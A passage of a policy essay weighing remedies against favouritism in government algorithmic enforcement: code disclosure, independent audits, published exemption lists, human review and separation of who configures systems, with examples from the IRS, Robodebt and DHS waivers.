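Campaigners often ask governments to publish the source code, as they did in Poland. Publishing it helps most when the rule in the code is itself unfair. Katyal (2022), in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. A court objected that nobody had told her what factors the algorithm considered, which the code might have shown.

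Code is less useful for checking an individual result. In a Houston case, experts who had seen the source code of a system for scoring teachers concluded that the teachers still could not "meaningfully verify" their scores. Code also doesn't normally include the exemption list or the record of overrides, so publishing it would not have revealed either gap in the invented audit.

Disclosure can also help people evade the rules. If tax software ignores deductions below $50,000, a taxpayer who has read the code can claim $49,000. People who can pay an expert to study the code and rearrange their finances would benefit most, so full publication could make enforcement less equal. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to publish their AI code where practicable, but not if this would create an identifiable risk to their operations. Officials could apply that exception to most enforcement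 software. Showing the code to an independent examiner avoids much of the problem, as long as the public has reason to trust the examiner.

### Auditors and exemption lists

Independent audits have the strongest record among these remedies, at least for finding problems. Outside researchers working with IRS staff measured the racial disparity in tax audits, and the agency's inspector general found gaps in its AI screening of partnerships. Both had access to records that the IRS controls. The Oversight Board could not make the comparisons it wanted because it could not get the names on Meta's lists.

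Officials can also capture an auditor, either by choosing a friendly one or by keeping a critical one short of money and data. The American rules require a review, but the reviewer is a colleague of the people who built the system, and an agency can waive the review. One protection is to give the same data to several auditors with different sponsors, including one chosen by the political opposition. An auditor who ignored an obvious gap would then risk being contradicted by the others.

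An auditor can check an exemption list more easily if the agency has to publish it. A minister might not ask for an exemption that voters could read about. Some names have to stay secret, such as those of undercover officers, but the agency could still publish the number of people on the list, their categories and who approved their exemptions, and show the names to the auditor.

There is little evidence that publication works. The ban on auditing Donald Trump's existing tax returns was public, and it was still in effect six months later. American agencies must publish any waivers from the minimum practices for high-impact AI, and FedScoop found hardly any. The Department of Energy had used a waiver to skip an independent review. Agencies may rarely need waivers, or they may find it easier to reclassify a system than to justify an exception in public.

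### Asking for a human

A right to human review mainly helps wrongly punished people who know how to complain. Suppose 1,000 rich people and 1,000 poor people receive wrongful fines, and a reviewer cancels every fine she reviews. If 90% of the rich and 20% of the poor appeal, 100 rich and 800 poor people will still pay, even though the reviewer treats every appeal alike. Appeals also cannot reveal favouritism towards people who were never fined, because those people have nothing to appeal.

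Human reviewers can also bring favouritism back. Judges in Kentucky overrode the same risk score differently for Black and white defendants, and in the invented audit, the entire gap among detected owners arose when officials reviewed the software's findings. An agency can make such favouritism less likely by hiding names from reviewers and comparing the reviewers' decisions across groups.

An agency can help people who don't appeal by having reviewers check a random sample of all its decisions. When they find a faulty rule, the agency should correct every case the rule affected. With Robodebt, Australia instead accepted defeat in individual appeals and kept averaging other people's income to calculate their debts.

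### Who may change the settings

The remedies so far mostly find or correct unequal treatment after it has happened. Separating the people who configure a system from the people it covers could prevent some of it. Katyal similarly argues that an AI system's reviewers should be separate from it, as courts are from legislatures. Her European example, the impact assessments required by EU data protection law, is weak because the organisation that decides to process the data is also responsible for assessing the risk.

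China's pollution monitors are better evidence, because reported pollution jumped as soon as city officials lost control of the readings. But taking control of records away from officials does not constrain whoever is at the top. A country could make it harder for that person to act alone by requiring two officials from rival institutions to approve each exemption. Urgent exemptions could take effect immediately but lapse after a few days unless both officials confirmed them. Law-following AI might add another check by refusing to apply exemptions that nobody had lawfully approved, as long as the same officials could not reconfigure it.

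Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the US Department of Homeland Security's revised directive, by contrast, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date and does not have to be disclosed to Congress or the public.

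The directive requires waivers to be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so the department should still have to report any waiver of the minimum practices for high-impact AI and publish a summary. But that duty may not cover the department's own prohibitions, in which case the chief AI officer could lift one without telling anyone outside the department.
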